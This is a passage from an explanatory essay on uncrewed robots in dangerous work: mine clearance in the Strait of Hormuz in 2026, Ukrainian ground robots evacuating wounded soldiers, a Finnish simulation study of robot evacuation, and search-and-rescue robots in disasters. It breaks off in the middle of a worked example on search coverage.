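The three ships were far away when they were needed, with one in the Indian Ocean and two in Singapore in mid-March. Accounts differ on when Iran began laying mines. Military Times cites reports of mines by 11 March, while Slayton (2026), in *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says*, puts the start in early April.

On 11 April two American destroyers passed through the strait, beginning a wider mission to clear it of mines. Underwater drones were to join within days, according to *U.S. Forces Start Mine Clearance Mission in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) by US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Johnston's *U.S. Navy Stages for Mine Clearance as Hormuz Blockade Begins* reported that the Navy was also rushing Avenger-class mine countermeasures ships to the region.

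Two weeks later there was still no sign of American warships clearing mines in the strait. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the Navy also had divers and small bomb-disposal teams in the region, who were less obvious targets.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, expected the work to take a few weeks. According to Janes, he based this on a wargame with two possible minefields, each 40 km by 100 km. A sonar that scans a strip 600 metres wide needs about 70 passes to cover one field, and the wargame required 280, enough to cover both fields twice.

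If each scan runs the full 100 km, the scans total 28,000 km. At an assumed 5 knots, one vehicle would take about 126 days without a break, and six vehicles would take three weeks. If the vehicles were available only 29% of the time, as the sweep system was in its test, the search would take more than ten weeks. Clark's estimate also assumed that Iran would offer little resistance to the uncrewed systems.

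The clearance took about four months, during which the US and Iran exchanged strikes. CENTCOM released little information at the time. The main account is a *Financial Times* report of 6 September, based on people familiar with the operation. Several other outlets summarised it.

According to Israel Hayom's *Secret Navy SEAL operation in Strait of Hormuz revealed* (2026), small teams of divers from the SEALs, the Navy's special forces, worked from rubber boats, mostly in darkness. Robotic boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar. Some missions may have started from the *Miguel Keith*, a large ship used as a floating base. The three littoral combat ships had been in the Indian and Pacific oceans since at least early June.

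The evidence that divers then placed the charges is good but less direct. Bill Hamblet, a retired Navy captain, told the *Financial Times* that a sonar search is "usually followed up" by a diver who swims to the mine and attaches a charge. He was describing normal practice, and added that robots carrying explosives could also do the job. The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy SEALs carried out covert four-month mine-clearing mission in Hormuz* says only that divers "may still have had to approach" the mines. But the Navy probably would not have used teams of divers for four months if robots were destroying all the mines.

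None of the accounts reports any American casualties from this dangerous work at night. But the Navy has not published the number of dives, so nobody outside it can work out the risk per dive.

Estimates of the number of mines also varied. In March, sources told Reuters of about a dozen. On 26 June the International Maritime Organization estimated that about 80 lay in the usual shipping lanes, according to Wittels, Smith and Longley (2026), in *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz's Shipping Lanes*. Iran had just agreed in an interim peace deal to remove the mines itself, within 30 days according to Lin and Eqbali (2026), in *Shipping groups want mines cleared, TSS restored for normal Hormuz traffic*. It was unclear how many it removed, which makes it harder to say what the Americans achieved. By August, American officials were calling figures of 80 to 150 mines "outdated", as The Maritime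 Executive's *IMO* reports, but they gave no updated figure.

### "We got the job done"

In late August Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, announced that the shipping lanes were clear of Iranian mines. He credited "a combination of Navy divers, Navy SEALs, and U.S. air power", as quoted in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026). His list didn't include uncrewed vehicles, although CENTCOM had promised them in April. He also didn't explain what the aircraft did. They may have protected the divers or attacked Iranian minelayers, or helicopters may have destroyed some mines with the Archerfish.

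Cooper's claim covered only the established lanes, while President Trump had said a few days earlier that all mines were gone from the strait's international waters. According to Slayton, Cooper didn't say how many mines his forces had removed. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships, warned the same week of drifting or uncharted mines in and near the established lanes and said that surveying and clearance were still going on.

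Cooper and the maritime authorities could both have been right. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 80 mines and the teams had a 95% chance of clearing each one, independently of the rest.

expected number left = 80 × 0.05 = 4

chance of clearing all 80 = 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 2%

If the teams had a 99% chance of clearing each mine, fewer than one would remain on average, but the chance of having cleared them all would be only about 45%. To be 95% sure that none was left, they would need a 99.94% chance of clearing each mine.

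Clearing a mine also requires all four steps to work. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the teams will clear only 81% of the mines and leave about 15 mines behind.

Searching again helps a lot if the misses are random. Two independent attempts at each mine, each with a 95% chance of success, would leave an average of 0.2 mines and give an 82% chance of a clear lane. But misses often have a common cause. If mud covers eight of the mines and the sonar can't penetrate it, a second pass with the same sonar will miss those eight again. This is one reason a navy might want several kinds of sensor, and perhaps a diver as well.

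Safe voyages are limited evidence that the strait's usual lanes were clear of mines. Cooper said that American forces had helped 1,500 vessels through the strait, and maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strikes, according to Stephen N R. If each passage carried a 1 in 500 risk of a strike, there would still be a 5% chance that all 1,500 would be safe. At the 2025 average of 138 passages a day, the same risk would mean a strike about every four days. The Americans were also sending ships along a southern route near Oman, so many of those voyages are not evidence about mines in the usual lanes.

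A cleared lane can be mined again. The US military said that on 30 August it struck rocket launchers on the Iranian island of Larak that were about to fire new mines into the strait. Small boats cross the strait every night, and a tanker executive quoted by The Jerusalem Post said it wouldn't take much to put a mine back.

Iran also benefits if shipowners merely believe there are mines. Its Revolutionary Guards said on 25 November that two tankers had hit mines and caught fire on an unauthorised route, according to Reuters' *Iran says ships hit mines in Hormuz, warns vessels to coordinate passage* (2026). A few days earlier, *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026) reported that naval experts doubted Iran's almost daily claims of this kind. Even if a ship did hit a mine in November, that wouldn't show that the divers had missed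 it in August, because Iran could have laid it since.

### The British and French force that waited

Britain had gone further than the United States in planning to keep divers away from mines. The Royal Navy withdrew its last crewed minehunters from the Gulf and replaced them with uncrewed systems that work from a support ship, the *Lyme Bay*. The ship's equipment includes the Defender, a drone that carries an explosive charge and is particularly useful against mines floating just below the surface. Ukrainian forces already use it, according to *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape* (Schuler, 2026).

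Lieutenant Commander James Carpenter, who commands one of the Royal Navy's diving squadrons, said bomb disposal should "use remote means whenever possible". Even so, the *Lyme Bay* carries more than 270 sailors, including over 100 mine-warfare specialists.

The British force reached the Middle East in June (Schuler, 2026, *UK Minehunting Force Arrives in Middle East*). France sent two minehunters in July, and in October a French admiral said that its ships and autonomous systems were "ready to go now". But Britain and France had agreed to start only after the fighting stopped. As of 26 October, they were still waiting (Hilotin, *Europe's Navy Eyes Hormuz*).

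The force with the clearest plan to send robots to mines instead of divers had not yet tried it in the strait. Waiting made sense because the robots' operators need a ship or boat nearby, and Iran had threatened to attack any warship that entered. Even if robots kept divers away from the mines, the *Lyme Bay* would still be exposed to missiles.

### Which jobs the machines took

| Step | Could a machine do it? | What published accounts say about Hormuz |
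|---|---|---|
| Detection | Yes, with sonar or a laser | Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed |
| Classification | Partly, with people checking the results | No details |
| Identification | Yes, if the camera can see well enough | No details |
| Neutralisation | Yes, with a robot that carries or attaches a charge | Divers took part, and robots may have destroyed some mines |

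The uncrewed vehicles mainly replaced a ship's crew, and divers still did the step that brings a person closest to the explosive. In earlier decades, dozens of sailors would have gone into the minefield aboard an Avenger to search it. In 2026 uncrewed vehicles did much of the searching, with a few people nearby in rubber boats. This probably put fewer people in danger from mines, though those in the boats had little protection from Iranian fire.

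None of these accounts reports that the littoral combat ships were in the strait, so they aren't evidence that the ships failed there. The Navy may have doubted the ships' equipment or been unwilling to risk a large ship close to Iran when a rubber boat could do the job unseen. The ships' uncrewed boats can also operate from shore, so some of the robotic boats in the strait could have been the same model. The Navy hasn't said which vehicles it used, how many it lost or how often they were ready to work.

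The Navy also hasn't said how many mines it found, or how many of them divers destroyed by hand. If robots destroyed most of the mines and left only the difficult ones to divers, the plan to take people out of minefields came close to working. If divers destroyed most of them, the Navy had a much better way to find mines but still relied on people to destroy them.

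## How do ground robots bring wounded soldiers back from the front?

On much of the Ukrainian front, medics can't reach wounded soldiers because Russian forces watch the roads and fields with drones, and people carrying a stretcher are slow, close together and easy to see. Many units now send a ground robot instead, controlled by operators at screens some distance from the front line.

### Why the wounded wait

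First-person-view (FPV) drones cause most of the injuries. The pilot sees through the drone's camera and steers it into the target, so the drone can follow a moving person, unlike an artillery shell. A battalion's chief medical officer estimated the share of injuries at about 90%, according to the Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine’s drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive* (2026). Medics quoted in Manila Bulletin's *High-tech drones turn Ukraine's front line into a deadly kill zone* (2025) said they had not treated a gunshot wound for months. A medic told the German broadcaster DW that the area these drones cover, which soldiers call the kill zone, is now 20 to 25 km wide in places.

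Drone pilots can hit several people at once when they attack a rescue party. Russian troops listen to Ukrainian radio and send drones as soon as they hear the word "evacuation", a medic told the Kyiv Independent. They often find a new casualty collection point, where medics take over the wounded, within hours, and they attack the roads and bridges that lead to it. Armour gives limited protection. Asia Times describes an M113, a tracked armoured carrier, whose crew set out to fetch one casualty. A drone hit the vehicle and killed the driver, and six more soldiers were injured in later attempts to rescue the same man.

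After losses like these, a commander may prefer to wait for fog or a gap in the drone attacks. In the 92nd Assault Brigade, which lost that driver, casualties waited a week on average and some waited a month. Soldiers quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Wounded warriors can wait months for evacuation* knew of longer delays. Olena Ivanenko, a medic, could not reach wounded soldiers she heard on the radio, though they were less than a kilometre away, according to International Business Times' *Drones are forcing military medics to find new ways to retrieve wounded*.

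While wounded soldiers wait, their comrades treat them. Doctors advise by video, and aerial drones bring medicine, sometimes in syringes prefilled by medics. This can keep a soldier with an amputation alive for weeks. It helps much less with internal bleeding, or with wounds to the head, chest or groin, where a tourniquet can't help. One medic estimated that 80% of the soldiers whom timely evacuation might have saved died at the front. That is one person's impression, but it fits what the battalion's medical officer saw further back, where most arrivals had only light injuries.

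Long waits for evacuation also make it hard to judge robots by how many of their patients survive. A soldier who lives for 33 days until a robot arrives has already survived the period in which the worst wounds kill. A high survival rate among the people robots bring back would therefore not prove that the robots had saved them.

### One evacuation, step by step

Ukrinform's *Evacuation Under Fire* follows a mission by Ukraine's 57th Brigade near the ruined town of Vovchansk. The mission lasted nearly 12 hours, after several hours of preparation in which mechanics replaced bearings and checked the robot's tracks. Planners choose a route, and an aerial drone usually flies over it first to look for damage and for Russian drones lying in ambush. Crews like snow, rain and fog because Russian pilots see less, although their own operators do too. ArmyInform's *Evacuation of three wounded using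 a UGV* (2026) describes a crew that had to guide its robot "blindly by coordinates".

Getting the 57th Brigade's robot to its launch point still put people in danger. A pickup truck carried it over ground with no road. The driver turned back at once, then called to report that the truck had lost "half the engine". In the 92nd Brigade, the man who delivers the robots carries a shotgun to defend against drones. His company commander, Eugene, told Asia Times that they never send people within five kilometres of the front if a robot can do the job.

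At Vovchansk the robot set off along a programmed route, and its pilot, Serhii, steered it round craters and debris. It reached the first position late in the evening and delivered food before going on to the wounded man. Detours are normal. The battalion's commander said they can easily turn a planned 10 km trip into 20 km, so the crew has to watch the battery. A glide bomb can leave a crater five metres deep in the road, and a fallen tree may block the only way through.

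Somebody then has to put the casualty on the robot. Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation* reports that a medic talks to him by radio and helps him prepare. Sofia Menichuk, who runs a treatment point for the 3rd Assault Brigade, told the Kyiv Post that a robot can drive up to the entrance of almost any fighting position. A pickup truck might have to stop dozens of metres away, and soldiers would have to carry the casualty across open ground. But Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s frontline is place where humans can’t survive alone* shows that airborne troops near Pokrovsk still had to carry a man by stretcher to the robot's pick-up point. A robot may be unable to help a soldier who is alone and can't move, even if it stops beside him.

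Serhii's passenger could travel, so soldiers laid him on the platform, covered him with a blanket, and sent the robot back to meet the pickup truck. The truck took him at full speed to a stabilisation point, a makeshift hospital where medics control bleeding. Surgeons further from the front then do enough to get the patient to a city hospital.

Menichuk's brigade typically needs about three hours for an evacuation, while the 57th may need 15 to 20 hours. Evacuations also need many people. The 3rd Brigade has to coordinate six or more elements, including drone crews, front-line troops and ambulances, and one member of staff watches over 25 video feeds. The 32nd Brigade needs ten people to pilot five robots, and others to prepare them, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Steel instead of soldiers* (2026). A crewed ambulance would probably need fewer people but would put them inside the kill zone.

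### Keeping the link and guarding the robot

Operators usually have more than one way to reach the robot, such as Starlink satellite internet, direct radio, a mobile-phone network or a fibre-optic cable. Many units also build a mesh network, in which each radio passes on signals from the others, so a message can take another path if one radio fails. The 92nd Brigade's signal typically reaches about 7 km, or 30 km with a transmitter on a small aircraft. The brigade sometimes sends a second robot forward as a relay. One of its vehicles has 16 connection points and switches between them automatically.

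Backups help less if they fail for the same reason, as with repeated sonar searches for mines. Starlink terminals rely on satellite navigation to find their position, so a jammer that blocks it can also cut the link. The operator then loses the robot's position and the video at once.

Eugene once helped a unit drive a casualty 1.7 km on a robot connected only through Starlink. The connection dropped about every five metres, and the trip took two and a half hours on an open road inside the kill zone. He said the mission succeeded by luck and thought that 95 out of 100 like it would fail.

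If the operators expect to lose contact, they can park the robot under cover first. Parking is much simpler than having the robot choose a detour on its own, as the vehicle did in the fictional case from Hepworth and colleagues. Ukrainian developers are working on autonomous navigation, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. For now, bringing a casualty back depends mostly on a human operator and a working link to the robot.

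Other units try to keep Russian drones away. The 3rd Assault Brigade often flies its own FPV drones above the route to attack ambushers, and sometimes sends a second ground robot loaded with jammers. Other teams distract the enemy or fire artillery. Shooting down an FPV drone is still difficult. Andriy Kushnerov, who commands a robot platoon, says in LB.ua's *Evacuating wounded from kill zone* (2026) that gun turrets have trouble detecting one against trees and may have only 50 to 100 metres to react. A drone flying at 100 km/h would cover that distance in two to four seconds.

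A ground robot is harder to detect than a truck because it is lower, raises less dust and is easier to hide under branches. Electric robots are also quiet and give off little heat. But artillery and about 15 FPV drones attacked one robot during a mission by the 1st Separate Medical Battalion. Maksym Shtrul, a company commander in the battalion, said it would be wrong to conclude that Russia systematically hunts the robots. The chief medical officer of the Khartiia Brigade, further north, had seen Russian drones begin to target them intensely, so the threat may differ between sectors.

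### How many missions are evacuations?

Ukrainian robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (2026) reports 31,769 missions in November and 203,019 in the first eleven months of the year. Units log each mission in the army's DELTA software, and specialists at a government technology agency verify it.

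Ground robots carry supplies on most of these trips. In its first year, the Third Army Corps carried out more than 18,000 robot missions and evacuated more than 600 wounded soldiers, according to Kohanets in *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers*. That is about one wounded soldier for every 30 missions. Evacuations may be an even smaller share of successful trips, since some robots carry two or three people.

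National counts also show far more supply missions than evacuations. In two weeks of December 2025, officials verified 4,300 supply missions, while ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) put the number of verified evacuations at about 60. The system had only just started recording evacuations, so it may have missed many. The two categories also overlap. In ArmyInform's *Cars No Longer Drive on This Road* (2026), an operator was delivering mines by robot in Pokrovsk when he saw a wounded soldier, and the robot evacuated the soldier.

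Some of the growth since January may come from better records. Units earn reward points for verified missions, so they have a reason to report them, and the number of units using robots rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026). The totals cover only completed missions, so they can't be used to calculate how often robots fail, and not every completed mission saves a life.

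Robots can be the main way that wounded soldiers leave the front even if evacuation is only a small part of the robots' work. Menichuk said in November 2025 that robots evacuated about 80% of the wounded in her brigade, the 3rd Assault Brigade. But that brigade is one of the army's best-equipped, and when the Kyiv Independent visited the front two months later, many units had no robots for evacuation. The 1st Separate Medical Battalion lends its crews to such units. According to Khomenko in *Ukraine pulls off six drone-led evacuations in 24 hours on the frontline*, the battalion completed six evacuations in one day in April.

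### What happened in the Finnish simulation

Army units choose which rescues to publicise, so researchers in Finland tried to measure success and failure under the same conditions each time. For *Feasibility of evacuation from the front line using unmanned ground vehicles*, Halme, Andersson and colleagues (2026) ran virtual battles with 470 participants, most of them conscripts. In each battle, a platoon defended a position against a larger mechanised force with artillery. Eleven groups each fought four battles, 44 in total, in two landscapes and with two kinds of robot control.

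The defenders had three small evacuation robots close behind their line. Each was a virtual model of the Laykka, a Finnish vehicle, with a stretcher added for the experiment. A combat lifesaver, an ordinary soldier with extra medical training, brought each casualty to an exchange point and loaded him onto a robot's stretcher. The robot then drove him to a collection point about 500 metres from the front.

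The enemy destroyed or damaged most of the robots:

loss rate = 70 ÷ (44 × 3) = 70 ÷ 132 ≈ 53%

The 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 62%. This is probably too narrow, because it treats the 132 robots as independent even though one artillery barrage could hit all three robots in a skirmish. The percentage also measures losses per robot per battle, not per rescue. A robot that waited under cover and never carried anyone still counted as a loss if a shell hit it.

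The defenders tried to evacuate someone in 20 of the 44 skirmishes (45%). They began 46 evacuations, and the success rate is based on 34 of them. Of those 34, robots brought the casualty out in 22, enemy fire or a breakdown stopped five, and the scenario's time limit ran out during the other seven.

success rate = 22 ÷ (22 + 5) ≈ 81%

The 81% estimate has a confidence interval of 62% to 94%. It leaves out the seven attempts that were cut off, because nobody knows how they would have ended. Halme and colleagues also calculated the rate with those seven counted as successes, because no enemy was close by when time ran out, and got 85%. Counting all seven as failures would give 65%. The true success rate for those 34 attempts lies between these two figures, and 81% is a reasonable estimate if the interrupted trips were about as dangerous as the others. It is unclear from the results what happened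 to the other 12 evacuations. If those 12 and the seven interrupted attempts all failed, the rate would be 22 out of 46, or 48%.

In the "autonomous" condition, the combat lifesaver gave commands such as "follow me" on a tablet and believed that the robot was carrying them out by itself, but an officer was reading the commands and driving it. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method. It is a sensible way to learn how soldiers would work with a machine that nobody has built yet, but it gives no information about how well software would drive. One officer ran all three evacuation robots in both conditions from outside the expected fighting, and his virtual soldier could come back to life if the enemy killed it.

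The two conditions made little difference to the combat lifesavers, but the researchers concluded that a lifesaver couldn't both steer a robot and care for the wounded during a fight, so a remotely controlled robot would need a separate operator. Ukrainian units also use separate operators.

The study did not measure survival because the simulator doesn't model wounds in enough detail, and it left out journey times for a similar reason. An evacuation counted as successful if the robot retrieved the casualty, who might still have died on the way or soon afterwards. The simulation also had no aerial drones or jamming, the two main dangers to robots in Ukraine, so its 81% figure is not a forecast for a 20 km drive under FPV drones. The simulation is still useful evidence that soldiers would load casualties during a battle and that robots close to the fighting are likely to get hit.

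### Why the field figures disagree

Reports from Ukrainian units range from a loss every 30 missions to almost a loss per attempt.

| Where | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 92nd Assault Brigade (The Strategist) | Two robots lost in 60 missions | Recent missions, not necessarily evacuations |
| 32nd Mechanized Brigade (RBC-Ukraine) | 38 robots lost, with more than 500 successful missions | All kinds of mission since the unit began |
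| 38th Marine Brigade (Kyiv Independent) | Robots fail to reach positions four times out of five | One officer's estimate, for trips of any kind |
| 1st Separate Medical Battalion (Euromaidan Press) | About four robots used for one casualty | One of its first major evacuations |

The first row comes from Eugene, interviewed for The Strategist's *Ground robots are transforming battle-casualty evacuation in Ukraine*. He is apparently the same commander who expected 95 failures out of 100 when another unit relied on Starlink alone. If so, his estimates of the failure rate varied widely with the route and the radio link. His own unit's losses are also low partly because it calls off some missions. On the night Asia Times visited, his team called off an evacuation and completed it the next night. A unit that waits for good conditions will lose fewer robots per mission, but its patients will wait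 longer.

The marine officer told the Kyiv Independent that robots fail to reach the positions four times out of five, in a passage about both drones and terrain. The Lowy Institute later added "in some conditions" when it repeated the figure. The figure measures how often robots fail to arrive rather than how often evacuations fail, although robots that rarely reach a position can't rescue many people from it. A robot that fails to arrive hasn't necessarily been destroyed either. The 92nd Brigade has a robot called Mr. Hook that tows back others that have broken down, so a failed mission there may not mean losing the vehicle.

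Distance matters as well. Suppose that a robot runs a 2% risk of destruction for every kilometre it drives.

chance of surviving 1 km = 98%

chance of surviving 64 km = 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 27%

The first distance is about that of a round trip in the Finnish simulation. The second is how far a robot drove in November 2025 to bring a soldier out of a village under Russian control, according to *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike* (Haladei, 2025). (An article from West Point's Modern War Institute places him 64 km inside Russian-held territory, but that figure seems to be the length of the drive.) The rescuers made seven attempts and lost six robots, four of them from neighbouring units. The robot that finally reached him hit a mine on the way in, drove 37 km on a damaged wheel and survived a bomb from a drone.

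A unit can fail on most attempts and still bring back most of its wounded if it has enough robots and the casualty lives long enough. If each attempt had a one in five chance of success, seven independent attempts would give a 79% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not quite independent, since Russian pilots may keep watching the same road. Published cases also overrepresent rescues that eventually succeeded. In ArmyInform's *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026), the medical battalion succeeded after ten failures, but units have little reason to publish an account of eleven attempts that ended with the soldier's death. The ArmyInform account also gives the same 64 km distance and the same duration, to the minute, as the November rescue, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

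None of these figures shows whether the robot was carrying a patient when it was hit. That is the most important fact for the patient, who has to wait longer if the robot is lost on the way out but may be killed if it is lost on the way back.

### What the patient goes through

The wounded soldier usually travels without a medic, so little treatment is possible on the way. The vehicle may have a microphone and a speaker, which let him describe what is wrong, but a remote listener cannot tighten his tourniquet. If he starts to bleed heavily, the robot may have to stop at another Ukrainian position so that someone there can help.

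Most robots that carry casualties are cargo carriers. Kushnerov told Euromaidan Press that a man in body armour may not be able to lie straight in the metal box or raise an injured leg, and that two soldiers in his unit don't fit at all. Someone lying on his back can choke if he vomits. Units add stretchers and padding themselves. The Termit, a common tracked model, has no suspension. One operator who drove a man 15 km described the ride as "a shaking basket", and another worried about tipping his patient over.

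Comrades often leave the casualty's helmet and armour on and cover him with a ballistic blanket against fragments. Cold is also a danger in winter. The Khartiia Brigade's medical chief explained that heavy blood loss already lowers a person's temperature, and that cold weather shortens the time a tourniquet can stay on without risking the limb. Several hours on an open platform must make both problems worse.

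A closed capsule offers better protection. The Maul, a wheeled robot based on a quad bike, has an armoured one, which kept its passenger unhurt when the drone's bomb struck during the November rescue. But passengers can't see what is happening and may struggle to get out, and a manufacturer working on a similar capsule worried about claustrophobia. The Maul's top speed of 60 km/h or more is also of limited use on broken ground, and it averaged 13 km/h on the November trip.

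If a robot stops on the way back, it can leave the wounded soldier stranded. An operator called Magician was transporting a casualty when his robot hit a mine and smoke filled his screen. He thought the soldier was dead until he saw him crawling away, which a patient who was unconscious or strapped into a capsule could not have done. The team sent a second robot.

In August 2026 a robot had carried two wounded men part of the way back, but at dawn they lay strapped to it in the middle of a road while a Russian drone hunted it. Vladyslav Polskyy, a company commander, then took the risk that the robot was meant to remove. He told LB.ua that he decided another robot would take too long, so he drove out in a pickup without a jammer or body armour and brought the men back.

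Crews can also endanger themselves by going out to repair stranded robots. An officer of the 32nd Brigade went with two comrades to fix two robots that had broken down on the way to a wounded soldier, one with a cracked track and the other with an electronic fault. The fog lifted, they missed their vehicle, and they came under rocket fire before walking 15 km to safety with the wounded man. Russian troops exploit such repair attempts by landing a drone next to a disabled robot and waiting for someone to come.

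### "Because there is nothing else"

Ihor Lutsenko, a serviceman who founded a centre that supports drone reconnaissance, thinks these vehicles are "generally not suitable for evacuating wounded people". He objects that they travel at 7 to 10 km/h at best and that many never arrive. He wrote that units use them "because there is nothing else". He would prefer a heavily armoured vehicle, with or without a driver, fitted with screens, jammers and active defences against drones.

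Several officers also want more armour. A medical chief in the National Guard told a Ukrainian outlet that his corps lacked 80% of the armoured medical vehicles it needed for the second stage of evacuation. With more robots and more armour, he expected to cut the journey from eight hours to three. Colonel Kostiantyn Humeniuk, the chief surgeon of Ukraine's medical forces, told The Strategist that using any armoured vehicle for the first stage, taking the wounded off the battlefield, was practically impossible. Both could be right if robots cover the few kilometres nearest the front and armoured ambulances meet them further back. Lutsenko's ideal vehicle might manage the whole trip, but he admits that it would need testing.

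Soldiers who work with these robots also disagree about whether to build special ambulance models. The head of the Khartiia Brigade's robot unit wants one, arguing that a supply robot can't meet a patient's needs. A drone specialist in the 93rd Brigade, who goes by Electric, prefers a modified supply robot, since crews drive those hundreds of kilometres a day and know that they work. Electric's argument is strong while robots often fail to arrive at all, because reliability then matters more than a better stretcher. It would weaken if a dedicated model proved just as dependable, and the Maul's dozens of successful missions suggest that one could.

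Most soldiers who use the robots accept the criticisms but answer that the alternative is usually worse. Menichuk said that more soldiers would die without the robots. Khartiia's robot chief calls them "a last resort", for when no safer way is left. This is a good rule if the casualty would otherwise stay where he is until he dies. It is harder to apply when fog might let a pickup truck through the next morning, because the commander has to weigh a bad robot journey tonight against a night's delay and the risk to the truck's crew.

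## What can robots do in disasters, extreme cold and deep water?

Rescue teams at an earthquake or on a mountain also have to decide whether to send a machine, send people or wait. They face unstable concrete, gas, cold and deep water. The people they are looking for may die within minutes or survive for more than a week.

A rescue consists of four jobs: searching for the person, reaching them, assessing their condition and the dangers around them, and extracting them. Searching and extraction can each take days. Hernán Gil, a guard in the underground car park of a shopping centre, survived under the desk in his booth when the building collapsed after two earthquakes in northern Venezuela on 24 June 2026. A rescuer from the Costa Rican Red Cross first heard his voice about 100 hours after the earthquakes (MercoPress, 2026). Freeing him took another three days of round-the-clock work according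 to Crellin (2026), or more than 100 hours according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Up to 300 people worked in shifts to prop up the structure while rescuers tunnelled despite rain and aftershocks.

If a robot had found Gil on the first day, he might have got out about three days earlier, but the tunnelling would have taken just as long. None of these accounts mentions a robot helping with the tunnelling.

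### Searching a collapsed building

*Venezuela quake* (Johnson, 2026) reports that five days after the earthquakes, the United Nations was coordinating more than 2,200 rescuers from 27 countries, with 140 search dogs. Diálogo Américas describes how a Belgian Malinois called Bart found the exact spot where rescuers could reach two trapped minors after more than 96 hours. By then, the period with the best chance of finding survivors had ended, according to BBC Mundo's *Perros, drones y detectores de sonido*.

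Firefighters from Los Angeles County brought dogs and listening devices. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a man with a bullhorn demanded silence before they used the devices. A hovering drone would presumably have to land to keep the site quiet, so adding machines can interfere with a method that already works.

Mexico's Topos Azteca brigade used Israeli drones to look for victims in places too dangerous to enter, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli Drones Aid Earthquake Rescue Efforts in Venezuela* (2026). How many people the drones located is harder to establish. The trade site Commercial UAV News argues that thermal drones "would have been invaluable" for finding survivors in the rubble, which is a claim about what they could have done. A thermal camera measures the temperature of the surfaces in its view, so it could pick out someone in an open gap but not someone under a concrete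 slab.

Snake robots can get a camera under a slab if there is a gap to crawl through. Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* describes a team that took several there. The team reached Miami with its robots within 24 hours of a request for help, but did not begin work until six days after the earthquakes. One researcher drove the robot from a distance and repaired it, while rescuers and residents watched the camera's pictures. The team helped search several sites between 30 June and 3 July and found no survivors.

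A search that finds nobody can still be useful, because rescuers can then dig elsewhere. The same laboratory took a snake robot to Mexico City after the 2017 earthquake. According to *Snake Robot Urban Search After the 2017 Mexico City Earthquake* (2018), the robot let rescuers see into two voids that ordinary search cameras couldn't reach, and the team confirmed that an open area inside the building was empty.

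A robot can also help assess the danger in a void before anyone enters. In Israel, rescuers send drones into buildings damaged by missiles to look for the safest way in, according to JNS's *Drones playing key role in hunt for the missing after Iranian missile strikes*. The article relies on the head of a company that makes such drones, but the practice makes sense because a drone can be lost to a falling ceiling without anyone being hurt.

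Assessing a survivor is harder. A camera and microphone may show that someone is conscious and let them say where it hurts, but a medic has to reach them to stop bleeding or to treat a crushed limb before rescuers lift the weight off it.

Extraction still depends mostly on people. K24 Digital's *Trapped miner rescued from flooded tunnel after 14 days* (2026) describes how army divers rescued a miner after a dam burst at a Mexican gold mine in March 2026. He had spent two weeks in a flooded tunnel 300 metres below ground and was standing in waist-deep water when they found him.

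### A robot at the valve

A field report by Lichtenfeld and colleagues, from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the German Rescue Robotics Center, describes how a robot opened a valve beside a reactor containing explosive gas at a German chemical plant. Nobody was missing, but the report is useful for judging rescue robots because it covers the equipment that failed as well as what worked.

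The robot had to reach an upper floor, find the right reactor and turn the valve by at least 45 degrees. The team first practised on a similar valve in another building. The robot could reach it, but only by raising itself on its flippers, which might have tipped it over. The plant's locksmiths made an arm extension that ended in a loop of metal rope. The loop had some give, so the operators didn't need to position the arm exactly. They marked the tool with yellow tape to see it in the dim light, and fastened it firmly because dropping it could have set off an explosion.

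The drive to the valve took about ten minutes, although the distance was short. Debris and pipes got in the way, but the extension worked. A drone was supposed to give the operators a second view from inside the building, but they abandoned the flight because the drone's radio signal couldn't get through the walls. They used another drone to watch a flowmeter from outside, which confirmed that the inert gas was flowing.

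None of the ground robot's work was autonomous. The team had built a box of sensors for it, with thermal cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Software could have used these to map the building and help with the driving. But the box wasn't sealed against acid or water, and it needed a Wi-Fi link, which the team had no time to set up over more than 200 metres. So the robot went in with only its built-in cameras and the manufacturer's radio, which needed two relays on nearby roofs. About a year later, researchers walked through the building with a handheld scanner and made the kind of 3D map that would have helped the operators.

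Lichtenfeld and colleagues think it would have been particularly useful for the robot to drive itself to a chosen point, since everyone knew roughly where the reactor was. They also warn that research software is less reliable than commercial software. The robot was near a gas that a shock could detonate, so ten minutes of careful manual driving was probably better than risking a software fault.

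The operators were at a safe distance during the most dangerous step, but people may have been exposed to some radiation beforehand. The team chose a robot small enough to carry up a narrow staircase that it would have struggled to climb by itself. If people did carry it, they were close to the reactor before the robot started work.

### How likely is a search to succeed?

In the plant, the team knew what it was looking for and roughly where to look. In most searches, planners have to spread a limited number of searchers over a large area, and they need to estimate how likely the searchers are to find someone who is there.

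Search planners start with the sweep width, which measures how well a searcher detects a particular kind of object in particular conditions. It is the width of an imaginary strip in which a perfect searcher would find as many objects as the real one does. The sweep width is larger for a person in a bright life jacket on a calm sea than for a person in dark clothes among waves.

Coverage compares the total strip searched with the area:

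coverage C = sweep width × track length ÷ area

Suppose that a vehicle with a sweep width of 0.4 km travels 108 km in an area of 100 km².

C = 0.4 × 108 ÷ 100 = 0.432

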